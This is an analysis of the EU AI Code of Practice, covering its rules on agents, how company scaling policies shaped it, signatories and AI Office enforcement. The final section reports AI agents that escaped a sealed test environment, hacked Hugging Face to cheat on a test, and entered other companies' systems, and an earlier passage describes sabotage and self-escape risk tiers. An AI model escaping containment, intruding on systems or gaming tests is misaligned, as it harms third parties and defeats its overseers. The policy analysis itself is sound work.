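Long tasks also make accidents more likely. If each action has a 0.1% chance of causing a serious error, and the errors are independent, an agent that takes 1,000 actions has a 63% chance of causing at least one. A safeguard that seems adequate when tested on single actions may therefore be too weak for the whole task.

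The Code addresses part of this problem by requiring tests to match the expected use, so a company that expects customers to run agents for days cannot rely on tests of single answers. When companies identify risks, they must consider autonomy, long-term planning, the level of human oversight and interactions with other AI systems. The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* cites several of these provisions as covering agents, although the Commission describes its views as preliminary.

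The provisions on safeguards are weaker. The Code mentions ways to identify agents, protocols for communication between them and tools for monitoring incidents, but Gardhouse and colleagues object that it lists these only as examples. A company has to adopt them only if they are appropriate, and the company makes the first judgement on whether they are.

Gardhouse and colleagues also find little about human oversight in the Code, which does not cover emergency stops or procedures for supervising agents. They acknowledge that an automatic stop works only if someone has anticipated what should trigger it, and that some actions cannot be undone. The Code does, more generally, require every signatory to assess the risk of losing control of its model. A company with no dependable way to stop its agents would struggle to show that this risk was acceptable, but the AI Office would have to press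 the company on this.

When an agent causes harm, its tools, its settings and other agents may all have contributed. Gardhouse and colleagues therefore expect companies to have trouble establishing the causal link that triggers the duty to report. The Code reduces this problem by requiring a report on reasonable suspicion and allowing it to be incomplete. The root-cause analysis remains difficult because the necessary records may belong to a customer or a toolmaker.

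The criticism that the Act relies largely on reporting before release applies less to the Code, which can require an updated Model Report when a model gets new tools, uses more computing power per task or is used in new ways. A company that offers its own agent must also monitor the model as part of that agent. Model Reports still give the AI Office only occasional snapshots of agents whose behaviour can change from one task to the next.

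The Code works best when the same company makes the model and the agent, because that company can observe the agent and change both. If another business builds the agent, the model's provider may not know what tools the agent has or how long it runs, and the Safety and Security chapter does not apply to the business that built it. If the agent counts as a high-risk system, the Act's main requirements for such systems will apply from December 2027 at the earliest. Companies that make only the agent's tools often fall outside the Act's main categories.

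## How company scaling policies shaped the Code and how company frameworks compare with it

Some AI companies were tying their safeguards to their models' capabilities almost two years before the Code required it. Anthropic published the first scaling policy in September 2023. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, helped to invent the idea, and its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers that have published such a policy. The Code's Safety and Security chapter resembles these policies in several ways, but that doesn't show that the drafters copied them, since companies and drafters also drew on the same international work on AI risk.

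### The first scaling policies

METR developed the idea in 2023 with a collaborator, who later recalled in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that one aim was to put pressure on companies to prepare. If a company's policy said it was unsafe to train a model with a certain capability without certain protections, the company would have to build them or delay the model.

Anthropic's policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. EgoistAI's *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy* traces the levels to biosafety levels, under which laboratories need stricter containment for more dangerous pathogens. The analogy is imperfect because a laboratory usually knows which pathogen it is handling, while a developer has to find out what its model can do after training it. ASL-1 covered systems that add no meaningful danger, such as a chess engine, and ASL-2 covered Anthropic's early models. A model that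 passed capability thresholds, for instance by giving real help with biological weapons, needed the stronger ASL-3 protections against misuse and theft.

OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023. Google DeepMind followed in May 2024 with a Frontier Safety Framework built on "Critical Capability Levels". According to AGORA's *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0*, the first version covered autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and AI research.

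Companies found their own policies hard to follow. Anthropic (2026) reported on its policy page that, after a year, it had run one round of evaluations three days late and left basic elicitation techniques out of others. It had also been unable to establish the sixfold "scaling buffer" its policy called for, a margin meant to ensure that a model could grow considerably before becoming dangerous. Anthropic judged that these lapses posed minimal risk. It lengthened the interval between evaluations from three months to six and concluded that its policy needed more flexibility.

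### The Seoul commitments

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and the French developer Mistral, agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris, and to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless it reduced them. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep the model's risks below those thresholds.

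This Seoul commitment is close to the Code's rule for proceeding, which came fourteen months later. In both, the company chooses the thresholds itself. But no regulator enforced the Seoul commitments, and a company that ignored them risked only its reputation. Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* still lists them among the company's promises.

At the Seoul summit, governments also endorsed what a few companies had been doing. Under Article 56(1) of the Act, the AI Office must take "international approaches" into account in codes of practice. Company policies could therefore reach the drafters both directly and as part of an international agreement.

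### Who wrote the drafts and what they heard

The AI Office chose independent chairs and vice-chairs to write the Code and required them to have no financial interest in the outcome. Three working groups produced what became the Safety and Security chapter. Matthias Samwald chaired the group on risk assessment, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chaired the group on technical safeguards, and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament, chaired the group on governance.

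The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) reports 427 submissions to the opening consultation, 354 responses to the first draft and 336 to the second. The chairs also met representatives of member states and the European Parliament, and held separate workshops for providers. These workshops gave companies that make models a channel of their own, in addition to the survey and working groups open to other participants.

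Companies mostly wanted room to adapt. When Anthropic announced in July 2025 that it intended to sign the Code, it argued that the best policies are flexible and noted that it had revised its own several times. AI Frontiers reported that 46 chief executives instead asked for a two-year pause in the duties for general-purpose models. Civil-society groups largely won their demand for outside evaluation but lost most of what they wanted on compulsory assessment of risks to fundamental rights.

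### How risk tiers changed between drafts

The first draft of the Code, from November 2024, covered the Framework in one measure and scattered related requirements through the rest of the text, which some respondents found unclear. The European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, from December, brought the requirements together, partly to explain what risk tiers were for.

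The second draft committed companies to "describing and justifying risk tiers in their Framework for each systemic risk" they identified. A company could define the tiers by capabilities, harmful scenarios, expected harm, scale of use or a combination of these. At least one tier for each risk had to be unacceptable, though a tier could count if it was unacceptable only without safeguards. Where possible, companies would define their tiers "on a fixed and comparable scale across Signatories", and they would follow any AI Office guidance on how much risk was too much.

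This draft also included performance indicators. One was the percentage of identified risks for which a company had defined an unacceptable tier, with a target of 100%.

In March 2025, the third draft removed the indicators and put more weight on reporting. It committed companies to "determining the acceptability of the systemic risks" from their models and kept the principle that higher tiers should bring stricter duties.

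The final text requires capability-based tiers for the four specified risks and makes estimates of harm optional. It no longer requires an unacceptable tier or mentions a scale common to all companies. The December draft would also have required companies to estimate when they would reach every remaining tier and describe the milestones they expected on the way, but the final Code requires only an estimate of when they will pass the highest tier they have reached so far.

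On risk tiers, the Code moved closer to the companies' own policies during drafting. Capabilities, at first one option among several, became the required starting point, and the drafters dropped a common scale that would have let the AI Office compare different companies' tiers. Corporate lobbying may explain this, but so may the difficulty of writing one scale for risks that nobody knew how to measure.

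The December draft listed five compulsory risks. One of them, large-scale illegal discrimination, was later dropped. The remaining four are close to the categories in OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, which covered cybersecurity, weapons, persuasion and model autonomy.

### How strong the evidence of influence is

The best evidence that company scaling policies shaped the Code is in its second draft, which required a Framework to follow the state of the art, "taking into account other Frameworks or similar policies that are publicly available". In December 2024, the companies' scaling policies were the public documents that best fitted this description.

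The drafters also adopted the logic of those policies as a principle, proposing "if-then" requirements under which a company whose model had capability X would put safeguards Y in place. The third draft left out that explanation, but the tiers still work this way. Both drafts named industry best practice among their sources. When choosing the compulsory risks, the drafters considered whether existing work, including work by some providers, had shown that companies could assess those risks.

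Anthropic made the most direct claim of influence in its July 2025 announcement, which said the Code's mandatory Frameworks "build upon Anthropic's own Responsible Scaling Policy". Anthropic benefits from being seen as the source of a European standard, so its claim is weaker evidence than the drafts. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (2025), from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, gives a more detached account. It describes proposals such as the Code as building "indirectly" on both company frameworks and older risk management standards, and adds that such proposals often leave the relationship implicit.

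In their statement on the final text, reproduced in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act's *AI Act Documents*, the chairs called the chapter "the best framework of its kind in the world". They credited feedback from providers, civil society and independent experts, which is consistent with company influence but does not show how much there was.

The evidence that company policies shaped the Code's list of risks is weaker. Recital 110 of the Act, which lawmakers adopted before the AI Office appointed the Code's chairs, already cites "international approaches" that draw attention to weapons, offensive cyber capabilities and loss of control, and it also mentions disinformation. The Code's second draft cites four international documents to support its choice of risks, including the G7's code of conduct for developers of advanced AI and an interim scientific report on AI safety, but not the Seoul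 commitments. The list's match with OpenAI's original categories could therefore come from a shared source.

Other similarities are even weaker evidence that company policies shaped the Code. Anthropic evaluated its models every six months under its 2024 policy, and the Code requires updated reports on the most capable models at the same interval, but six months is a common interval for periodic reviews. Company policies and the Code also share the sequence of identifying, analysing, judging and reducing risks, but this sequence is standard in risk management and older than any AI company's policy.

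The companies' clearest contribution to the Code is the link between capability levels and safeguards. They plausibly also influenced which risks the Code covers, but that influence is hard to separate from the Act's.

### What the Code took over and what it added

The table compares typical company policies from before July 2025 with the final Code.

| Element | Company policies | The Code |
|---|---|---|
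| Capability thresholds | Central to most policies, usually in words | Compulsory for the specified risks, and measurable |
| Safeguards for each level | Common, with varying detail | Compulsory in outline for every tier |
| Condition for proceeding | The company's own promise | A commitment that the AI Office can check |
| Allowance for error | Occasional | A safety margin in every decision |
| Harmful manipulation | In OpenAI's policy until April 2025 | A compulsory risk |
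| Probability and severity of harm | Rarely estimated | Estimated for each identified risk |
| Outside evaluation | At the company's discretion | The default, with exceptions |
| Reporting | Whatever the company chose to share | Full Frameworks and reports to the AI Office |

The Code took the elements in the first three rows at least partly from company policies. The safety margin also comes partly from them, since Anthropic's first policy had a scaling buffer. The Code's version is broader because it also covers safeguards that fail and tests that miss something. Signatories could have the same trouble Anthropic had with its buffer, because they must justify a margin without much better methods for calculating one.

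Of the Code's additions, the requirement to estimate a risk's probability and severity may be the most demanding in practice. AI Frontiers observed in July 2025 that companies typically compared test results with capability thresholds without estimating the risk itself. No company's policy at the time covered all four specified risks thoroughly. Anthropic's did not address manipulation, and Meta's omitted loss of control.

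OpenAI's first policy covered manipulation. A model reached the most serious level for persuasion if it could convince almost anyone to act against their own interests. In April 2025, a month after the third draft of the Code, OpenAI moved persuasion out of its Preparedness Framework and said it would handle the risk through its rules for model behaviour, limits on political campaigning and investigations of misuse. It argued that persuasion did not meet its definition of severe harm. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger thezvi found this unconvincing, and accepted that society would have to deal with much of the problem but didn't think this excused OpenAI from tracking it. In July 2025, the final Code made manipulation a compulsory risk.

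The Code lets companies decide how many risk tiers to have, what to call them and where each one starts, so it did not require Anthropic to keep its AI Safety Levels (ASLs) or OpenAI to adopt them.

### METR's template for a Framework

A company without a framework can start from METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), which METR released for anyone to copy. The November 2025 version marks whether each passage comes from the Code or the Act, from California's SB 53, or from neither. Passages from neither are METR's own examples or best practices that the Code requires only in general terms.

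METR does not believe that its template is state-of-the-art or reduces risks to acceptable levels, and does not guarantee that it complies with the Code. A company that adopted the template unchanged would therefore struggle to justify its Framework as state-of-the-art if the AI Office asked.

The earlier version, from August 2025, shows what measurable tiers could look like. In its example for cyber offence, METR sets the threshold at a model that can solve, half the time, hacking challenges that would take a typical human expert eight hours. The company must secure the model's weights against most malicious attackers before developing it. Before release, it must also verify the identity of customers who want the advanced hacking abilities, and monitor for misuse.

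For AI research, the example tier begins when a model can complete realistic machine-learning projects that take experts at least eight hours, again with 50% reliability, or when it more than doubles the speed of researchers' work. A separate tier covers sabotage, such as a model secretly undermining safety research or helping itself escape. METR separates the two because a model could be good at one but not the other.

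The weapons tier, which is less straightforward, covers help that would make non-experts significantly more likely to succeed with a chemical or biological weapon that could kill more than 100 people. METR measures this by comparison with Claude Opus 4, ChatGPT Agent and Gemini 2.5 Deep Think. The developers of these models had each added safeguards because they could not rule out that their model had reached a similar level. A new model with comparable scores on biology tests would count as reaching the tier unless better evidence showed otherwise.

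METR leaves radiological weapons out of this tier because it expects them to kill relatively few people, and it leaves out nuclear weapons because attackers cannot easily get the materials. Both arguments are reasonable, but the Code lists these weapons as part of a specified risk, so a signatory would still have to assess them and show why its tiers were suitable.

Tiers like these also go out of date. In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it was then preparing. Critical is the top level in its Preparedness Framework. According to METR's template, companies whose models have already reached its example tier for weapons need a second tier.

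### How published policies measured up in 2025

The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025) and its companion tables, from November 2025, compare the public policies of eight developers with the Code. The Institute found no safety framework for three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud. The other five developers had policies, but none closely matched the Code's requirement for measurable tiers.

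Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta described their thresholds mostly in words. The Future of Life Institute found no clear link between Anthropic's and OpenAI's thresholds and particular tests, so an outsider could not tell which test result would mean that a model had crossed a threshold. Anthropic had acknowledged that it was uncertain how to choose a specific threshold. It shared a more detailed list of worrying capabilities only with selected organisations. This could work under the Code, since the AI Office sees the full Framework even if the public does not.

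Under its framework, Meta would release a model at the moderate risk level, hold it back at the high level and stop development at the critical level. But a model reached the critical level only if it could "uniquely" enable a catastrophic attack. On a strict reading, a model that could enable such an attack would not reach the critical level if a rival's model could enable it too.

xAI was the only one of the five to base its thresholds mainly on numbers. Its models had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, and be dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a test of whether models lie under pressure. These figures are easy to check, but they measure how a model with its safeguards behaves and not what it is capable of. A very capable model that refused 96% of the restricted questions would pass. The Code requires capability-based tiers for exactly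 these risks, so xAI's thresholds would not have been enough on their own, and the Institute found that they did not trigger any specific safeguards either.

This comparison shows more about the companies' voluntary policies than about their compliance with the Code. Anthropic and OpenAI wrote their policies before the Code's final text existed, and a company can send the AI Office a separate Framework.

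### The frameworks in force in late 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI have since done just that, and each now has one document for its own purposes and another for regulators.

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect in July and sets thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, for misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and for AI that automates research. Anthropic describes the policy as voluntary and uses separate documents to address legal requirements that go further. The main one is its Frontier Compliance Framework, introduced in December 2025 to comply with SB 53 "and other regulatory requirements". The framework also covers cyber offence and nuclear and radiological weapons. Anthropic did not mention manipulation when it announced the framework, but its current page of voluntary commitments lists it among the risks the framework covers. The company probably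 added manipulation because of the Code, since SB 53 does not name it as a catastrophic risk.

OpenAI made a similar split in May 2026. OpenAI (2026) calls the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach and uses a new *Frontier Governance Framework* to show how its practices fit SB 53 and the Code. The new framework follows the Code closely, with risk tiers for all four specified risks. These include manipulation, which OpenAI had removed from its safety frameworks a year earlier.

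However, OpenAI's definition of systemic risk may be too narrow. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* reports that it covers foreseeable events that could kill more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage in a single incident. SB 53 uses almost the same figures. The Act's definition has no such minimum and includes harm to fundamental rights and society. Using AI to distort an election might kill nobody and damage no property, but the Code's manipulation category is meant to cover that kind of harm.

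Google DeepMind has a single public document, the *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, and its language suggests that the Code now also influences the companies. The framework concerns risks from "high-impact capabilities", the Act's term, and contains a "risk acceptance determination", a phrase from the Code. The company will review the framework at least once a year, and sooner if it has reason to doubt that the framework is adequate or that staff are following it, which is almost exactly the Code's rule. Google DeepMind also adopted a new security standard that covers insiders and well-resourced attackers other than states, the same groups that the Code requires every signatory to defend against.

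No developer based in the EU appears on METR's list of twelve. Mistral is the obvious candidate because it made the Seoul commitments and, by Epoch AI's estimates, has trained models above 10^25 FLOP. As a signatory of the Code, it must give the AI Office a Framework but may not have to publish even a summary, so the AI Office can compare Mistral with its American rivals in ways the public cannot.

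### Thresholds for chemical and biological weapons

Public thresholds are easier to compare for this risk than for the other specified risks. The table shows OpenAI's general levels, which it applies to every risk it tracks.

| Policy | Lower threshold | Higher threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 3.4 | Significantly helps people with a basic technical background make and use weapons with serious potential for catastrophe | Replaces the rare experts needed to develop novel weapons that could do as much harm as COVID-19 |
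| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework version 2 | High: could amplify existing routes to severe harm | Critical: could open unprecedented new routes to severe harm |
| Google DeepMind, version 3.1 | Helps actors with low to medium resources, with a material risk of significant but not severe harm | Helps the same actors enough to add expected harm "at severe scale" |
| METR's August 2025 template | Makes non-experts significantly more likely to succeed with a weapon that could kill more than 100 people | Left for the company to define |

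Anthropic and OpenAI separate their risk levels mainly by whether the danger is known or new. Google DeepMind separates them by the amount of harm and assumes the same attacker at each level. A model that could help a chemistry student make a known poison that might kill 200 people would reach METR's tier. Under Google DeepMind's policy, it might reach only the lower threshold, depending on what the company means by "severe". Under Anthropic's, its level would depend on whether 200 deaths count as catastrophic. Three careful companies could therefore get the same test results for the same model and place it at different levels.

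The companies also use different baselines to measure how much a model helps. Google DeepMind's baseline is a world without generative AI. For its higher threshold, Anthropic suggests a world with only the best models of 2023. Both avoid the rising baseline that Ziosi and colleagues warned about.

None of the three company thresholds contains a test score. Anthropic says it cannot yet give "highly specific advance detail" on the evaluations that will show whether a model has passed a threshold. That is a fair description of the science, but it doesn't satisfy the Code, which requires measurable tiers in advance. METR's comparison with earlier models comes closer to meeting this requirement, because a company can run the same biology tests on its new model and check whether the results match those of Claude Opus 4.

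The frameworks also differ in the security they call for. RAND, a research organisation, rates how well a company protects its model weights on a five-level scale. Google DeepMind recommends a strengthened level 2 for models that reach its higher threshold, while METR's template requires level 3 for its only tier. For novel weapons, Anthropic recommends that the whole industry reach roughly level 4, but in its own plan it promises only protections at least as strong as ASL-3, applied to more kinds of use. The AI Office could reasonably ask Anthropic why its own models don't need the security it recommends for everyone.

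### Whether companies have loosened their policies

In April 2025, shortly before the final Code, OpenAI dropped persuasion from its framework. In May, Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard to exclude all sophisticated insiders. The standard had previously excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. The Code requires every signatory's Security Goal to cover insider threats, so a company would need a good explanation to rely on an exclusion that broad.

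The largest change came afterwards, in February 2026, when Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy. The old policy committed the company to reducing its models' risks to acceptable levels whatever its competitors did. The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit to following" the industry recommendations unilaterally. The new policy also no longer organises those recommendations around AI Safety Levels.

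Anthropic's reason is that a careful developer that pauses alone may make the world less safe, because the developers with the weakest protections would then set the pace. It says this situation has not yet arisen. It still promises to delay development if it has a clear lead with a highly capable model and cannot make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained.

One critic, commenting on the LessWrong version of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, called the move from an unconditional policy to a conditional one "massive" and said that Anthropic employees had never told them the commitments depended on other companies making similar ones. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* was more forgiving. It argued that being honest about constraints was better than retaining commitments the company would not follow in practice, but expressed concern that other developers would use the change as an excuse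 to weaken their own policies.

The rewrite also added obligations. Anthropic now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, and will have an outside reviewer assess the report if it covers a model that can automate AI research and leaves out important information. If Anthropic justifies going ahead mainly by arguing that rivals already pose similar risks, its board and a separate oversight trust must both approve the report. These rules make it easier to see how much risk the company is taking, but they don't limit that risk.

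*Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* identifies two main changes, which are that it tracks some risks earlier and raises the security standard for misuse. But it leaves more to the company's judgement on misalignment. The Future of Life Institute reads version 3.0 as requiring automated monitoring once a model reached the first level of a certain kind of reasoning ability. Under version 3.1, Google DeepMind periodically assesses the risk at the corresponding level and adds safeguards such as monitoring if it finds the risk unacceptable without them.

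The policy also allows Google DeepMind to consider rivals' models when deciding whether to release its own. If another public model has similar capabilities and weaker safeguards, the company may conclude that its own release adds little risk. This is sensible for a single release, because an attacker could use the other model instead. But if every developer reasons this way, the least careful one sets the standard for all of them. The Code's security exemption for models less capable than one that anyone can download relies on similar reasoning.

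The Code limits changes to a signatory's Framework but not to its voluntary policy. Anthropic could abolish its Responsible Scaling Policy without breaking the Code, as long as the Framework it gives the AI Office did not depend on that policy. If Anthropic loosened the Framework, it would have to send the Office the new version with an explanation, and the criteria would still have to be appropriate. It also could not make its commitment to proceed only with acceptable risks conditional on what competitors do. It could try to reach a similar result by defining "acceptable" relative to the risks competitors already pose. The Code does not expressly forbid this, so the AI Office would have to decide whether to accept it.

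## Who signed the Code and how the AI Office enforces the rules

The AI Office can hold only signatories to the Code's commitments, but since August 2026 it has had the same powers over signatories and other providers.

### Signatories and refusals

The Commission published its first list of signatories on 1 August 2025, a day before the duties took effect. About 25 companies had signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Many of the others were small European firms that probably have no model near 10^25 FLOP, so the Safety and Security chapter requires nothing of them for now. Providers can still sign the Code.

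The voluntary code with more than 180 signatories mentioned in Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) is a separate code on labelling AI-generated content.

Some companies signed with reservations. When Google announced its signature, its president of global affairs, Kent Walker, said the Act and the Code could slow the development of AI in Europe. He was worried about departures from EU copyright law, slower approvals and the exposure of trade secrets.

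Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. It said it supported AI safety but that other parts of the Code would harm innovation, and it called the copyright provisions overreach.

Meta refused to sign any part of the Code. Joel Kaplan, its chief global affairs officer, said in July 2025 that the Code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the Act. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, May 2026) still described Meta as the most prominent provider outside the Code. Kaplan's claim that the Code goes beyond the Act has some basis, since its criteria for acceptable risk go further than Article 55. But Meta still has to comply with that article, and it has no agreed description of what is enough to do so.

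No leading Chinese developer, such as DeepSeek or Alibaba, was on the August 2025 list of signatories. If these companies offer a systemic-risk model in the EU, they have the same duties as Meta. They may find it harder to show that they comply, because the Future of Life Institute found no published safety framework for either DeepSeek or Alibaba in late 2025.

### How supervision differs for providers that have not signed

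The AI Office mainly checks whether signatories follow the Code, but a provider that hasn't signed has to justify its own measures. In its guidelines, the Commission suggests that such providers compare their measures with the Code's and explain any gaps. It also warns them to expect more requests for information and for access to their models. According to Christoph, the Commission will also want more detail from them.

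Suppose Google and Meta each release a systemic-risk model on the same day. As a signatory of the Code, Google has to give the AI Office a Model Report by then and update it on a fixed schedule. Meta didn't sign, so it avoids this routine reporting, but the Office is more likely to send it formal requests for equivalent information under Article 91. Meta can be fined if it doesn't answer those requests properly.

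Signing can also reduce a fine, because Article 101 requires the Commission to take commitments under a code of practice into account when it sets the amount. This helps a company that has made a serious effort to keep its commitments, but is unlikely to help much if the company signed and then ignored them.

### The Commission's powers, from mildest to most severe

Under Article 88, only the Commission can enforce the rules for general-purpose models, and it does so through the AI Office. A national authority that is worried about a model has to ask the Commission to act. Christoph sees this as an advantage over EU data protection law, where enforcement is split among 27 countries and some authorities have too few staff.

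**Requests for information (Article 91).** The Commission can demand the documents that providers must keep under Articles 53 and 55, and any other information it needs to check compliance. Each request must state its purpose and set a deadline. Before a request is sent, the AI Office can start a "structured dialogue" with the provider, a formal conversation that may clear up the matter. If a company does not answer a request, the Commission can send a second one and then fine the company for failing to reply, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

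**Evaluation and access (Article 92).** After consulting the AI Board, the Office can test a model itself or appoint independent experts to do it. It can do this when the information it received was not enough to judge compliance, or when it needs to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after an alert from the scientific panel. The provider must then give access, which can include the source code, through an online interface or other technical means.

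This power matters most when the Office doubts a company's own results. For example, if a company reported that its model completed 38% of a set of hacking tasks, outside experts could repeat the test with ten times as many tokens and see whether the score changed.

**Orders to take measures (Article 93).** The Commission can require a provider to comply with its duties, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can order a provider to reduce a systemic risk only after an evaluation under Article 92 has raised "serious and substantiated concern". The Office therefore cannot order a new safeguard on the basis of a worrying Model Report alone, although it can try to persuade the company to add one.

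The Commission and the provider can also hold a structured dialogue at this stage. If the provider offers measures to reduce the risk, the Commission can make them legally binding and close the matter. Christoph compares this to EU competition law, where companies often end an investigation by promising to change their behaviour. Specific promises would be better for AI safety. A binding promise to "strengthen monitoring" would be hard to enforce, while a promise to keep test agents off the open internet would be fairly easy to check.

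Article 93 allows the Commission to restrict models from the European market. Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier said in September that it can restrict, withdraw or recall models "in extreme cases". Cornelißen (2026) writes in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that the Commission had not previously spoken publicly of a recall in connection with particular incidents. Barry Scannell, a partner at the Irish law firm William Fry, contradicted the text of the article when he told MLex (2026) that the Office cannot restrict models from the European market and can do no more than impose fines.

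Scannell argues more convincingly that, in practice, the Commission's main remedy against a provider that ignores an order is a fine, and that a model may remain available online whatever the Commission decides. A company that serves its model from its own computers can switch off access in the EU within hours, but nobody can recall published weights.

Article 101 caps fines at 3% of the provider's worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The €15 million limit applies to providers with turnover below €500 million, so a company with €100 million in turnover could be fined up to 15% of a year's revenue. Christoph calculates that 3% would be more than €9 billion for Alphabet, Google's parent company.

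The Commission can fine a provider that intentionally or negligently breaks the rules, ignores an order, refuses access to a model, or fails to properly answer a request for information. Published accounts disagree on the maximum fine for the last two. Christoph puts it at 1% of turnover or €7.5 million, but Article 101 sets a single maximum for all four. Christoph's lower figures resemble those in Article 99 for giving misleading information to national authorities. Foo's *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* gives a wider range, up to 7% of turnover, but that range covers the whole Act, including banned uses of AI.

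Before it fines a company, the Commission must send the company its preliminary findings and hear the company's response. The company can challenge a fine in the Court of Justice, which can cancel, reduce or increase it.

These powers do not yet apply to every model, because older models have until August 2027 to comply. The law firm blog WSGR Data Advisor (2026) advises providers to identify which of their models the AI Office can already act on and to document their reasons.

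### What the AI Office has done since August 2026

The AI Office sent its first formal requests, titled "Simple request for information", on 24 August. Mätzler found them less simple than the title suggests. He concludes that the Office expects companies to have used the grace period to check whether their models are general-purpose and systemic-risk models, prepare their documents, appoint a representative in the EU, and either sign the Code or find another way to comply.

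The first of the two subjects the requests covered was safety and security. Commission vice-president Henna Virkkunen told Euractiv that the Commission wanted to know how developers protect their models against theft by people or by an AI. It also asked how much access developers give outside evaluators, how they handle outside safety recommendations, and how they monitor a model's use after release. These questions closely follow Article 55 and the Code, especially the parts where companies' published documents tend to be vague.

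The second subject was copyright and transparency. More than 30 companies received questions about it, including some that had not published a summary of their training data or had ignored informal enquiries. Some reports give "more than 30" as the total for all requests, which can suggest that the Office questioned that many companies about safety. The number that received safety questions is not public.

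Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026) links the requests to a series of security incidents that summer. Those incidents may explain some of the safety questions, but hardly the copyright ones.

Virkkunen did not name the recipients, but said they included only some developers of the most advanced models, because the Commission was already in close dialogue with certain companies. Cornelißen likewise reports that the requests went mainly to firms without such informal contact. A formal request in August was therefore not a sign that the Commission suspected a company of anything in particular, and may only have meant that the company had been slower to begin informal talks.

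Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic received requests. According to the summary of that report in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), the AI Office had found that the documents the companies disclosed voluntarily were insufficient. It is unclear whether these were new requests. Virkkunen said in October that they covered security, external evaluation and monitoring of use, the same subjects as in August, so the two companies may have been among the original recipients.

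The AI Office also opened three channels for outsiders, which 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, describes:

- a complaint tool, open to any person or company that suspects a breach in an area where the AI Office has sole authority;
- a channel for downstream providers, the companies that build products on someone else's model, if they think the model's provider has broken its duties on documentation, copyright or cybersecurity;
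- a confidential whistleblower tool for people who work with AI providers.

The downstream channel could be especially useful for ordinary breaches, because a company that builds on a model soon notices if the documentation is missing or wrong. The whistleblower tool probably matters more for systemic risk, because only insiders are likely to know, for example, that a company tested a model for two days when its Framework required twenty.

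The Office has also appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing and evaluation. Cornelißen reports that by 10 September the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, had access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and was testing both. In May, the Commission was still negotiating for access to Mythos Preview. ENISA's access appears to rest on cooperation rather than a formal demand under Article 92.

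No formal evaluation, order or fine under these powers appears to have become public by early December 2026, but four months is too short to draw much of a conclusion. The largest online platforms' duties under the Digital Services Act began in August 2023. Christoph notes that the Commission opened proceedings against X within months but fined nobody in the first year. He argues that even those early proceedings made platforms take the law more seriously.

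### Whether the AI Office has enough staff

The chairs of the Safety and Security chapter had called for 100 people in the AI Office's safety unit. In July 2026, Stan reported 36 people in the evaluation unit, a little over a third of that number. But the two names differ, and a safety unit could include people who read Frameworks and negotiate with companies as well as those who test models, so the real gap may be smaller.

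The think tank Pour Demain, cited by Christoph, recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. Christoph adds that qualified independent evaluators are even scarcer than officials, and that the Digital Omnibus gave the Office more systems to supervise. The Commission's platform regulators started with more staff and could draw on years of experience in competition cases.

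The shortage affects model testing more than requests for information. A few officials can write to 30 companies in a week, though reading the answers takes longer. The Code suggests 20 business days of testing for most risks. A single team that tested one model for all four specified risks in turn would therefore need 80 business days, or about four months, and the company might release a successor in that time.

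The Commission can order a company to reduce a systemic risk only after an evaluation, so slow testing also delays its strongest response to a dangerous model. Outside experts and ENISA can do some of the work, but the Office will still have to choose a few models to examine closely and rely on the companies' own reports for the rest.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking abilities in an environment meant to be sealed off. The models used a previously unknown software flaw to reach the internet and, without any person telling them to, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing site. Stan reports that they did this to cheat on the test.

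According to Fortune (2026), the intrusion happened in early July. Hugging Face detected it independently and announced on 16 July that an autonomous AI agent had carried it out. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that the agents were its own (Arnold and Llerena, 2026, *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*). They ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and a more powerful, unreleased OpenAI model. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the intrusion "a significant security incident" (Fatimah, 2026, *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*). On 30 July, Anthropic said that some of its Claude models had entered the systems of three companies during cybersecurity tests.

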